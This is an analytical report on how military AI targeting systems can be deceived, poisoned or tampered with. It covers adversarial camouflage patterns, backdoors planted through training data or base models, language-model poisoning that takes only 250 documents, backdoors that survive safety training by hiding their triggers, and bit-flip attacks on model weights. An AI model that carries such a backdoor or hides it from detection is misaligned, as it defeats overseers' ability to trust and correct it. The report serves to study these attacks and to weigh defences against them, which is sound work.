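The patterns had a serious handicap, however, because the team designed all but one of them without averaging over conditions. The team designed one group on satellite images in which the pattern would have been about 48 metres wide, but the printed version was 1.2 metres wide. In a digital check, shrinking a pattern by about a tenth cancelled its effect. The one pattern designed for a range of sizes also failed, but that is a single attempt. The trial is therefore good evidence that a careless adversary will fail, but weaker evidence about a careful one.

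In 2026, Shrestha and colleagues tested their printable pattern with better controls. Against one model in simulation, it succeeded 69 percent of the time from 19 to 30 metres up but only 4 percent from 50 to 63 metres. The success rate also fell from 29 percent when the camera looked almost straight down to zero at more than 60 degrees from vertical. Against the four object detectors they tested, between half and nine tenths of the apparent success came from the presence of an object of that size, whatever its pattern.

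Shrestha and colleagues then put printed patterns on two die-cast model vehicles and took 21 pairs of photographs at scaled heights within the simulated range. The pattern failed in all 21 pairs. That result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 13.3 percent, and the simulation had predicted 12.1 percent, so the trial was too small to show whether the pattern works less often in reality than in simulation. They warn against citing the trial as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

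Distance probably explains much of the disagreement between these trials. The pattern worked best close up. The Jeep was filmed mostly from about twice the height at which the pattern had almost stopped working in simulation. This is a problem for an adversary who wants to hide a vehicle from an approaching drone, because the drone may detect the vehicle from far away, while the pattern is still a blur, and the tracker may then keep following the vehicle during the final run.

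### Infrared and radar

Infrared cameras register heat, so a printed colour pattern has little effect on them. Researchers change the apparent temperature of parts of a person instead. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports a cold patch that hid people from infrared pedestrian detectors in 92.59 percent of physical trials. In digital tests it also worked across nine detectors and five image collections, which suggests that an adversary would not need to know the exact model. The physical success rate is much higher than any of the printed vehicle patterns achieved outdoors. However, the result applies to pedestrian detectors, and a person seen by a high-flying drone covers far fewer pixels than a pedestrian in front of a car.

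*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports that some researchers have deceived infrared and visible-light detectors at the same time. This matters because many deployers hope a second sensor will catch what the first misses.

For radar, the evidence comes only from simulation. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) calculated how four metal reflectors on and around a vehicle would change its image in synthetic aperture radar. The arrangement fooled one recognition model 69.1 percent of the time. The simulated adversary had full access to the model but did not know the radar's viewing direction. Lemeire and colleagues note that nobody has yet demonstrated this against a real radar in flight.

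Radar could still be an attractive target for deception. Its images are hard for people to read, so analysts depend more on software and are less likely to notice anything odd. The experiments with blanked-out backgrounds also suggest that radar models rely heavily on the ground around a vehicle, which an adversary can alter without touching the vehicle.

### Ordinary camouflage and decoys

Armies have long hidden vehicles under nets and built dummy tanks, which requires no knowledge of neural networks. In a 2022 RAND report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues argue that many adversarial methods for hiding objects are not feasible in military operations because they require too much knowledge of the system. They add that some proven, ordinary techniques are more practical and more effective. Several of them also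 ran the desert trial, so the report and the trial are not independent.

The argument is strong for hiding vehicles. A net that covers a tank works against any camera model, requires no knowledge of its weights and also hides the tank from people. A bright printed square may hide the tank from one model but draw people's attention. A Ukrainian drone maker blames ordinary camouflage for automatic targeting catching less than half of targets, so such camouflage seems to defeat current systems fairly often. Designed patterns are less dependable at a distance. The simulated pattern that Shrestha and colleagues tested lost most of its effect above 30 metres, although a printed one that Du and colleagues filmed from 60 metres still sharply lowered the detector's score for one of three cars.

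None of these trials compared a designed pattern with a real net or a dummy vehicle. The closest comparison is with the random noise that Adhikari and colleagues used as a stand-in for a net. The designed pattern clearly beat noise of the same size, but a real net covers far more of the object. A small pattern might therefore be worth using on an aircraft or a ship, which is hard to cover completely, where a net is impractical. Adhikari and colleagues mention earlier work in which patches made a classifier label naval vessels as civilian.

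The argument is weaker when the aim is to make a weapon strike the wrong thing. A dummy missile launcher beside a clinic might draw fire, but people on the ground and human analysts could see it too. A pattern that only the model misclassifies could leave no obvious sign of deception, and investigators might blame an ordinary malfunction. So far, there is only poor evidence that an adversary could make such a pattern work reliably when it is viewed from the air.

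*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that an adversary who can gain access to an AI system will often find it more practical to manipulate it through an ordinary cyber intrusion than to design adversarial inputs. The sceptics seem right that printed patterns are a minor threat to drones searching for vehicles today. Their case is weaker for infrared, where physical tests of attacks have produced much stronger results, and RAND's report is four years old.

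### Defences and their cost

**Adversarial training** adds manipulated images to the training set. Engineers choose the weights that

minimise the average, over the training images, of the largest loss that any δ within ε can cause

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answer even after the worst small change to an image that engineers can find. The model has to stop relying on cues that are useful but easy to manipulate, so its accuracy on ordinary images usually falls. The best-known early test, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry and colleagues, 2017), used small photographs of ten kinds of object. Adversarial training raised accuracy on manipulated images from about 4 to 46 percent and lowered accuracy on ordinary ones from about 95 to 87 percent. In a weapon, a similar loss could mean more mistakes on every mission in exchange for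 protection against a manipulation that may never happen.

The protection also depends on engineers correctly guessing which kind of manipulation the model will face. A model trained against faint changes across the whole image may fail when the image contains a bright patch. Woo and Lee recommend training aerial detectors with patterns in realistic places, both on and around vehicles.

A **certified defence** provides a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer for a given image. One such defence against adversarial patches runs the model on copies of the image masked in different places, so that at least one mask hides the whole patch, and checks whether the answers agree. *PatchCleanser* (2022), by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, reports 83.9 percent accuracy on ordinary photographs, close to that of an undefended model. The method guaranteed a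 correct answer for 62.1 percent of the photographs if a patch covered no more than 2 percent of the image. The proof does not cover larger patches, which an adversary could use. The model must also process each image many times, which is a problem on a drone's small computer. These figures come from a model that assigns one label to a whole photograph, which is easier to defend than one that must find several objects.

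Other defences look for signs of manipulation. Software can search for unusual patches and smooth them out, but *Thermal Topology Collapse* found that such repairs had difficulty removing its cold patches. The 2026 review of drone-based vehicle detection mentions a method that recognises manipulation of a drone's guidance with over 90 percent accuracy. Even so, most of its alarms would be false if manipulation were rare, just as most of a target detector's alarms are false when targets are rare. Asking the model to explain its answer is also an unreliable check. Amoroso and colleagues describe a system that still correctly classified a slightly altered photograph of a truck, but whose explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky.

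RAND recommends combining different types of sensor so that an adversary has to deceive several at once. The benefit depends on how the software combines their readings. Suppose a camera and an infrared sensor each detect 90 percent of targets and wrongly flag 2 percent of harmless objects, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for reporting a target | Real targets detected | Harmless objects flagged | To hide a target, the adversary must fool | To create a false target, the adversary must fool |
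|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must agree | 81% | 0.04% | Either sensor | Both sensors |
| One sensor is enough | 99% | About 4% | Both sensors | Either sensor |

Neither rule protects against both kinds of deception. Requiring the sensors to agree better protects civilians and friendly forces, but the system then misses more real targets and an adversary can hide more easily. The figures are also optimistic, because fog or distance can affect both sensors together, and researchers have deceived infrared and visible-light detectors at the same time.

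Keeping the model secret makes all of these manipulations harder. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial manipulations. But a model is easier to keep secret on a guarded server than in a drone that the enemy may capture intact. For such weapons, encrypting the model and changing it often probably help more than any single improvement to its training.

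Amoroso and colleagues point out that no software update removes the underlying weakness, because it comes from the way these models learn. In 2019, DARPA started a programme to develop new defences against deception. Human review is still a useful safeguard for ordinary camera images, since a person who sees that the model has mistaken a school bus for an ostrich will not approve the strike. It is a weaker safeguard for radar images, and it is absent once a weapon selects its own targets. It also fails if the adversary has tampered with the training data, because the trigger can then be an ordinary object that no reviewer would find suspicious.

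## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An adversary who can influence training can teach the model to react to an object of their choice, rather than having to find a pattern that deceives the finished model. **Data poisoning** means tampering with training data so that the resulting model behaves as the tamperer wants. Some poisoning makes a model less accurate, which ordinary testing will usually reveal. A **backdoor** is harder to notice because the model performs normally until a chosen object or pattern, the **trigger**, appears.

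Testing reveals the accuracy lost to poisoned training data only if the test images are clean. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes an experiment on radar images of eight types of military vehicle from MSTAR. The researchers left the vehicles unaltered but added different background noise for each vehicle type. A classifier trained on these images scored 99.86 percent on test images altered in the same way and 82.18 percent on clean ones. A deployer who split one poisoned collection into training and test images would have seen only the higher figure.

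### Where an adversary can tamper with training

Developers of a target recognition model typically collect images, have people label them, and use them to adjust (fine-tune) a base model that someone else has trained on a much larger collection. Some developers hire another company to do the training. Each stage gives an adversary a different opportunity to tamper with the model.

| Stage | What an adversary could change | Who could do it |
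|---|---|---|
| Collection | The images | Someone who controls a website that hosts them, or the objects in them |
| Labelling | The class assigned to some images | A labeller or labelling firm |
| Pretrained base model | Weights that many developers start from | The publisher or distributor of the model |
| Fine-tuning | A small set of specialised examples | A contractor or insider |
| Outsourced training | Data, weights and the training procedure | The company that does the training |

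An adversary may be able to poison training images cheaply while they are being collected. Very large image datasets are often lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images again. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noticed that some of the listed domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve different images from the same addresses. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of the images in either of two popular datasets, which is 40,000 images in a dataset of 400 million. Earlier experiments had planted backdoors by poisoning about that share of the data, but the adversary in those experiments could also rewrite the captions, which a domain's new owner cannot do.

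A simple defence is for the publisher of a dataset to include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the image does, so that the user's software can discard images that don't match their hashes. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined added such checks after the researchers warned them. The checks also discard images that a website has resized for harmless reasons.

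A military that trains only on its own photographs avoids this problem, but few can do so. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) report in the TNO study *AutoDetect* that military developers are adopting open datasets and pretrained models because building without them is very slow or even impossible. Even a restricted collection is not entirely under the deployer's control, because many of its images show the adversary's equipment. Liezenga and colleagues point out that an adversary could put patches on vehicles or buildings it expects the deployer to photograph.

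Labellers would presumably still label a marked tank as a tank, so the marking alone could not teach a model to classify it as a truck. But the model might learn to treat the marking as a sign of a tank, just as radar networks learned to use the ground around a vehicle to identify it.

### How a trigger becomes linked to an output

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 images of tanks, and an adversary adds a small coloured square to 100 of them and changes their labels to "truck". Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss:

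total loss = loss on the 9,900 clean images + loss on the 100 altered images

Training could fit the altered images by making tank shapes count towards "truck", but that would increase the loss on the other 9,900 images. Linking the square to "truck" adds much less loss, because the square appears only in the altered images. Training therefore strengthens the weights that make this link and leaves the other weights mostly unchanged.

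In the earlier example, a tank got raw outputs of 2 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "car". If the square adds 4 to the output for "truck", a marked tank gets 2, 5 and 0, and the software reports a truck with a confidence of 0.95. Without the square, the scores are the same as before, so a test with a million unmarked tanks would not reveal the trigger.

In the best-known early experiment, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained detectors on American traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The detectors classified 90 to 94 percent of stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs. On clean images their average accuracy was 87 to 90 percent, compared with 90 percent for a detector trained without the triggers. The researchers also put a real sticky note on a stop sign near their office, and the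 detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. This test used one photograph, so it shows only that a physical trigger can work.

In a backdoored network, Gu and colleagues found groups of units that became active only when the trigger was in the image. This fits the explanation above that the network learns to recognise the trigger as a separate feature.

Everyday objects can also serve as triggers, but they have been less reliable. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a contest that used an image classifier with 16 known backdoors. The four that responded to a small added picture, such as a green star, worked 92 to 98 percent of the time. The eight that responded to real objects in the scene, such as a fork or a chair, worked 18 to 43 percent of the time. Even the lower rates could be enough against a weapon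 fielded in thousands of copies. If a trigger works 30 percent of the time and each encounter is independent, it has a 97 percent chance of working at least once in ten encounters.

*ODPure* (2026) lists three effects a trigger can have on an object detector. It can make the detector misclassify an object, miss it, or report one that is not there. An adversary that wants to protect its own tanks would make the detector miss them. To cause a strike on civilians or the deployer's own forces, it would need one of the other two effects.

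### One base model, many systems

A base model's early layers turn an image into general features such as edges, textures and shapes. Developers often keep these layers and retrain only the final layers for their own task. If the early layers include a feature that detects a trigger, that feature stays in every system built on them. The developers' own images do not contain the trigger, so nothing in their training removes the feature.

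Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives retraining by taking a backdoored detector of American traffic signs and retraining its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9 percent on clean images, slightly better than one built from a base model without the backdoor, so a developer would have had no reason to reject it. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6 percent. When the researchers amplified the units that detect the trigger 20-fold in the base model before retraining, the new network scored 68.3 percent on clean images and 45.1 percent with the trigger present.

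These drops are much smaller than the effect on the original detector. The inherited backdoor also made the Swedish network less accurate without forcing a particular answer. Reese and colleagues describe a newer method, BadEncoder, which plants a backdoor in a base model so that the backdoor carries over effectively to several later tasks.

Military systems that appear independent could fail together. A drone and the decision-support system that checks its reports may come from different companies and be trained on different images, yet use the same public base model. A trigger hidden in that model could affect both, so their agreement would be poor evidence that the target is real.

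### How many poisoned examples it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an adversary needs about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the model. Researchers had assumed that the adversary must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

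Inserting 100 poisoned documents did not create the backdoor, but 250 were enough for every size of model. For the largest, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training text. The pattern was similar when the team fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

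This matters most for the language models that merge and summarise intelligence, since developers normally train such models on enormous amounts of public text. Using restricted data would make it much harder to insert 250 documents, but if an insider or contractor managed it, the archive's size would offer little protection. However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether so few documents could teach a model something subtler, such as leaving a certain ship out of its reports. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

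Object detectors seem much harder to poison through data alone. Liezenga and colleagues tried it on a small set of 1,456 photographs of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, adding a patch to some of the training images and relabelling the objects in them as trucks. With 20 percent of the images poisoned, the patch caused the intended error at most 10 percent of the time. With 40 percent poisoned, that rate reached 52.2 percent at best, but the detector's score on clean images fell from 94.2 to 71.5 out of 100, which a deployer would surely notice. The detectors often mistook clean images for trucks about as frequently as patched ones, so they had learned mostly from the wrong labels rather than the patch.

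The finding that a small, constant number of poisoned documents is enough does not seem to carry over to this kind of poisoning. Forty percent of this collection is fewer than 600 images, which may seem close to the 250 documents in that finding. But the original version of the method poisoned tens of thousands of images, 30 percent of a far larger public collection, and succeeded only 48.5 percent of the time.

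An adversary who controls the training procedure can hide objects more reliably than one who can only poison the data. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of making a detector miss marked objects in photographs of everyday scenes. Methods that only poisoned the data hid between 29 and 98 percent of the objects, depending on the method and the detector. An approach that also changed the quantity that training minimises hid 97 to 98 percent with all three detectors. On photographs of real traffic signs with physical triggers, this approach hid roughly 60 to 85 percent.

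Data poisoning alone can thus work very well on some detectors, but an adversary could not count on it. Its failures can also be visible. One older method made detectors report the adversary's chosen class for over 99 percent of marked objects, but for 45 to 76 percent of them the detectors also reported the correct class. An operator who saw the same vehicle labelled both "tank" and "truck" might become suspicious, although a weapon programmed to strike any "tank" detection would still strike it.

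None of these photographs were aerial images of military targets. Still, the results suggest that a military with its own restricted images should worry less about a few poisoned images than about who trains its models and where the base model comes from.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a deployer who buys a model cannot always rule out a backdoor, however thoroughly they test it. They considered an untrustworthy company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants.

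The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a feasible amount of time,

| P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model) | is negligible

P means probability, and "negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n* as the length *n* of the secret key grows. In practice, the client would learn nothing useful from the test.

The first of two main results applies to any model, but only if the client can only submit inputs and see the outputs. It relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a hidden check that changes the model's answer only when the input contains a valid signature. The client would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. A client who can read the weights, however,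 might be able to see the hidden check.

The second result holds even if the client has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of model, including networks with a single hidden layer. The company trains on the correct data with the correct procedure and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure starts from. To tell the tampered model from an untampered one, the client would have to solve a problem that cryptographers assume no fast algorithm can solve. The problem concerns short distances in a high-dimensional grid for one kind of model, and finding a group of mutually connected points hidden among randomly connected ones for the other.

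Both results depend on those assumptions, and a fast algorithm for the underlying problem would remove the guarantee. The second result also doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in the much deeper networks that detect vehicles. The first is more relevant to weapons, because a military that buys a sealed targeting module can often do little except feed it inputs, and no number of such trials can rule out a backdoor of this kind.

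The proofs also require the adversary to do the training. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoned data alone would probably leave detectable traces. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an adversary cannot use poisoned labels to install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn from examples. If poisoned labels can teach a model to recognise a trigger, then the training procedure can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples as the adversary used could run the same procedure and recover the rule.

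The drawback is that the defender needs labelled examples of inputs that contain the trigger, and may not have any until the adversary has used the trigger. Kaneko also addresses how to reconstruct a trigger rule, which is a different problem from detecting whether a model has a backdoor.

A client can reduce the risk without testing the finished model. If it supplies the random numbers and requires a mathematical proof that the company followed the agreed procedure, the company cannot hide the second kind of backdoor in the model. Such proofs currently take a lot of computation to produce, and they work better when the company only rents out computing power than when it designs the model.

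### Finding backdoors in practice

Most real adversaries would not use such sophisticated methods, so ordinary detection may still catch them. The largest effort to develop such detection was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. From 2020, research teams received collections of models and had to identify which ones contained backdoors. Reese and colleagues wrote the programme's final report, published in January 2026.

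The teams developed two main methods. **Weight analysis** looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. **Trigger inversion** searches, for each class, for a small change that, when added to many different images, makes the model assign them to that class. If a tiny change is enough for "truck" while every other class needs a large one, the model may have a backdoor. This was arguably the more successful method in the programme, but it needs far more computation.

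The teams found that shortcuts learned from ordinary training data, such as the background cues described earlier, can behave like planted triggers. They called these shortcuts "natural trojans". This makes the results harder to interpret, because a scanner can raise an alarm about a model that nobody has tampered with. The alarm is still useful, since an adversary could exploit the shortcut.

It can also be hard to tell what a scanner has found. In the contest with 16 backdoors, one team reconstructed the triggers as pictures, and researchers asked 100 people to identify them from eight options. While 92 percent recognised a clownfish, only 5 percent recognised elephant skin, fewer than expected from guessing.

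Methods developed for one kind of model often failed on another. One reason, according to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), is that scanners for image classifiers rely on each image having a single label, whereas a detector reports many objects at once. ODSCAN, a scanner designed for detectors, fails when the backdoor does not turn one specific class into another. This gap could be serious for weapons, because an adversary might well want a trigger that hides any vehicle.

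Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for language models, because there are too many possible triggers to search. In one experiment in their report, researchers used triggers they already knew to build a test based on the activity inside a model. Across 40 backdoored language models, the test usually detected when a backdoor was active, with an average score of 0.935, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A deployer who suspects a backdoor couldn't build the same test, because they wouldn't know the trigger.

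Developers can also check the images before training. Liezenga and colleagues trained a network to compress and rebuild ordinary photographs. They then flagged images with a part that the network rebuilt badly, since an added patch looks unlike anything in a normal scene. In their military collection, the method ranks a random poisoned photograph as more suspicious than a random clean one 94 percent of the time, which is accurate enough to help a person decide which images to inspect. The method would miss a backdoor that uses unaltered photographs with false labels, though a second labeller could catch those. Researchers have shown that poisoning can also work with correct labels and changes that people can't see, which would get past both checks.

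### What retraining removes

The most obvious way to repair a model with a backdoor is to train it further on clean data, but this works only partly. Dunnett and colleagues retrained backdoored traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, and in most cases the trigger still hid more than 40 percent of the objects marked with it. More clean images might have removed more of the effect. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a language model switch from English to German. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data.

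Reese and colleagues describe research on language models whose backdoors survived standard safety training. Training against bad behaviour sometimes taught those models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoors instead of removing them. The TrojAI teams could weaken backdoors but could not be certain that a repaired model was clean.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor using only the model's outputs, even when the backdoor is undetectable. The method depends on being able to work out the correct answer for one input from the correct answers for others. The defender can then query the model on those other inputs instead of the one the adversary prepared. The classes of vehicles in photographs probably lack the mathematical regularity this requires.

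The surest way to remove a backdoor is to retrain the model from random weights, using data and software that the deployer trusts. This may be affordable for the small models on cheap drones, and Ukrainian firms already retrain theirs often. But if they start each time from the same pretrained base model, a backdoor in that model could carry over into every update.

### Whether anyone has poisoned a weapon

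There seems to be no publicly documented case of data poisoning in a fielded weapon. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real case of poisoning in a web-scale dataset. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), by Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, also cites no case. It nevertheless argues that the United States should secretly poison the military AI of rivals such as China and Russia, even in peacetime. A later section covers the law on such operations.

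The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and a deployer who found one would have good reasons to keep it secret. If a poisoned weapon hit the wrong target, investigators could easily attribute it to the ordinary errors described earlier.

Conti considers a compromised engineer on the adversary's side the most reliable way to poison the adversary's models, but also the hardest and riskiest. This fits the experiments on object detectors, where attackers who controlled training succeeded much more consistently than those who relied on poisoned images alone. He also warns that the United States is particularly vulnerable to the same methods, because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data.

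## Intrusion into the deployed system

An adversary who had no chance to tamper with training can still break into a weapon, or into a network it depends on, once the weapon is in service. The intruder may not need to know anything about machine learning, because changing one line in a settings file can be enough to redirect a weapon.

### What an intruder can change

| What the adversary changes | Access needed | What the weapon then does | Whether an operator would notice |
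|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Ability to write to the stored model or the computer's memory | Misses, invents or misclassifies objects, either always or only near a trigger | Soon if the model is ruined, probably not if it fails only near a trigger |
| Threshold or list of target classes | Ability to edit a settings file | Ignores real targets, reports more false ones or strikes classes the deployer excluded | Only by checking the settings, or after a wrong strike |
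| Update channel | The server or maintenance computer that supplies updates | Runs the intruder's software, as does every other weapon that takes the update | Rarely, because the update looks routine |
| Sensor feed | The software or cable between the sensor and the model | Reacts to a false scene | Only with a separate view of the real scene |
| Reference maps | The mission-planning computer or the weapon's storage | Flies to the wrong place and looks for targets there | If a video link or second navigation system shows the discrepancy |
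| Position signals | A radio transmitter within range, with no intrusion | Miscalculates where it is | If another navigation method disagrees |

The settings are the easiest of these to change for a specific purpose. An intruder needs a copy of the model and some skill to make it confuse one class with another, but anyone who can edit the target list can add "civilian car" to it. The deployer can also detect this change more easily, because a person can read a short target list before launch but can't check millions of weights that way.

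An intruder with access to the sensor feed can change every pixel after the camera has recorded it, which avoids most of the difficulties with printed patterns.

False maps and position signals also undermine a common safeguard, the rule that a weapon may strike only inside a set area. Suppose a drone finds its position by matching its camera view to stored images, and an intruder shifts the coordinates of every stored image 2 kilometres east. The drone will calculate that it has reached the permitted area when it is still 2 kilometres west of it. It could then strike outside that area even though the target recognition model and the area rule both work as designed. A false satellite-navigation signal can have the same effect on a drone that relies on satellites, but not on one that navigates only by camera.

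### What audits of weapons have found

Most public evidence about access comes from the United States, which publishes some results of its weapons testing. Vignard describes a 2014 review in which the Pentagon's testing director concluded that nearly all the weapon systems tested had significant cyber vulnerabilities. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, draws on test reports from 2012 to 2017.

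In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team worked inside a system for several weeks before anyone noticed. A third team found that a programme had fixed only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and used the same vulnerabilities to take control. The testers mostly used simple methods. Several systems still had the default passwords for their commercial software, which anyone could look up online.

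GAO picked striking examples from weapons still in development, so the examples do not give a failure rate, and developers may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons were fielded. But the testers also worked under limits that a real adversary would not face. One team had only 41 hours with a system, while officials said a determined adversary could spend months or years on one. The audit is good evidence that intruders could get into a weapon system, but it covered weapons in general rather than machine-learning targeting, so it provides no evidence of what they could do to a model.

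Later reports describe uneven progress. Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress* reports that a 2021 GAO audit found improvements, but that cybersecurity requirements were missing or unclear in the contracts it reviewed. MeriTalk summarises a Pentagon report based on well over 100 tests and other events. Testers playing the adversary sometimes found it harder to break in, but the Pentagon estimated that these gains were not outpacing foreign adversaries. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported that "relatively simple" intrusions by radio still caused critical disruptions to missions in the 2023 fiscal year, which is especially relevant to drones that depend on a radio link.

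Cyber testing during development is now mandatory for all US military systems, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) sets out the testing office's plans to find vulnerabilities early, when they are much cheaper to fix. But in June 2026 GAO found that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited the depth and breadth of the office's oversight, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

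The office's oversight list fell steeply in one year, to 173 programmes in 2025, according to Legis1. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* also notes that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem. Even so, fewer checks will make it harder to tell whether security has improved since 2018.

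### How a few changed bits ruin a model

An intruder who can reach the weights may have to change very little. Computers store each weight as a row of bits. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction:

weight = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction ÷ 1,024)

A weight of 0.05 has an exponent of 10, or 01010 in binary. Flipping the first of those five bits gives 11010, or 26, which multiplies the weight by 2^16 and turns 0.05 into about 3,277. That weight then dominates the sum it contributes to, and the error spreads through the rest of the model. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight by less than 0.1%.

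In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used a known weakness called Rowhammer to flip such bits on an NVIDIA A6000, a graphics processor (GPU) used in workstations and data centres. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells, and very rapid access to some rows can make charge leak from neighbouring rows. A program permitted to use only its own memory can therefore change another program's data.

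The team tested five image classifiers. Flipping a single exponent bit cut the accuracy of the best one from 80 percent to below 0.1 percent, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 classes. Two other flips, both in the fraction, had almost no effect. The published figures are the worst of 50 tries, each on a different weight, but eight tries were enough for an average loss of more than 99 percent of the original accuracy.

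The experiment required the intruder's program to run on the same processor as the model, with the memory's error correction switched off. Error correction stores extra bits that let the hardware repair one wrong bit in a small block and detect two. The team found that switching error correction on stopped their method but slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent.

Error correction now looks like a weaker defence. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) raised the number of bit flips on the same type of processor from about 16 to about 114,000 per gigabyte. With error correction on, they still caused errors that it could not repair, which crashed the processor about once an hour. They also used such errors to gain full control of the computer. *GPUBreach* (2026) had already reported gaining such control with error correction off, then tampering with models and stealing cryptographic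 keys, but it demonstrated the whole sequence on only one GPU.

An intruder can do just as much damage by changing the sign of the right weight. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) reports that flipping up to 100,000 random sign bits did not consistently reduce the accuracy of many image classifiers. But two well-chosen flips cut one classifier's accuracy by 99.8 percent, and one or two ruined two object detectors, which are closer to what a weapon uses.

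The most sensitive weights tend to be large ones in the early layers, where a model detects edges. Suppose a simple edge filter subtracts the brightness of one pixel from that of its neighbour. It gives 0.6 for an edge between pixels of 0.8 and 0.2, and 0 for a plain area where both are 0.5. If an intruder flips the sign of one weight, the filter adds the two values instead and gives 1.0 in both cases, so later layers receive the same value for an edge as for a plain area. Because the sensitive weights are concentrated, defenders can also focus on them. Galil and colleagues found that protecting a small share of the sign bits made models much more resistant.

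These memory experiments are more relevant to shared servers than to drones. A drone usually runs only its deployer's software, and an intruder who can already run a program on it could often edit the model file directly. A server for a decision-support system may run programs for many users, so someone with limited access could change a model they have no permission to modify. Galil and colleagues also list other ways to change stored weights, including malicious software with high privileges, compromised firmware and untrustworthy peripherals.

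### Quiet changes and seized control

A deployer would soon notice that a model was performing no better than chance and would stop using it. An adversary who wants a weapon to strike the wrong target at a chosen moment therefore gains more from a hidden change to the model.

In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer to put a backdoor into a working model. They mapped which bits would flip in a particular memory chip, then arranged the model in memory so that those flips produced the backdoor. The trigger worked nearly 90 percent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 83 percent. They used small networks that sort tiny photographs into ten classes, had full access to the weights and shared a computer with the model. Such networks usually score above 90 percent on these photographs, so retesting the running model might reveal the change.

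Checking the stored file would not reveal the change, because the attack alters only the copy in memory. Restarting the computer removes the evidence. The deployer could still detect the change with the comparison described earlier, by running recorded sensor data through a trusted copy of the model, if the recording included the trigger.

An intruder who seizes control of a system can adapt to events, but needs a live connection for as long as the control lasts. A quiet change requires access only once and can work on a drone with no radio, but the intruder has to predict the situation in which it will matter. Seizing control also tends to be more visible. For example, one test team in the 2018 audit made a message appear on users' screens with instructions to insert two quarters to continue.

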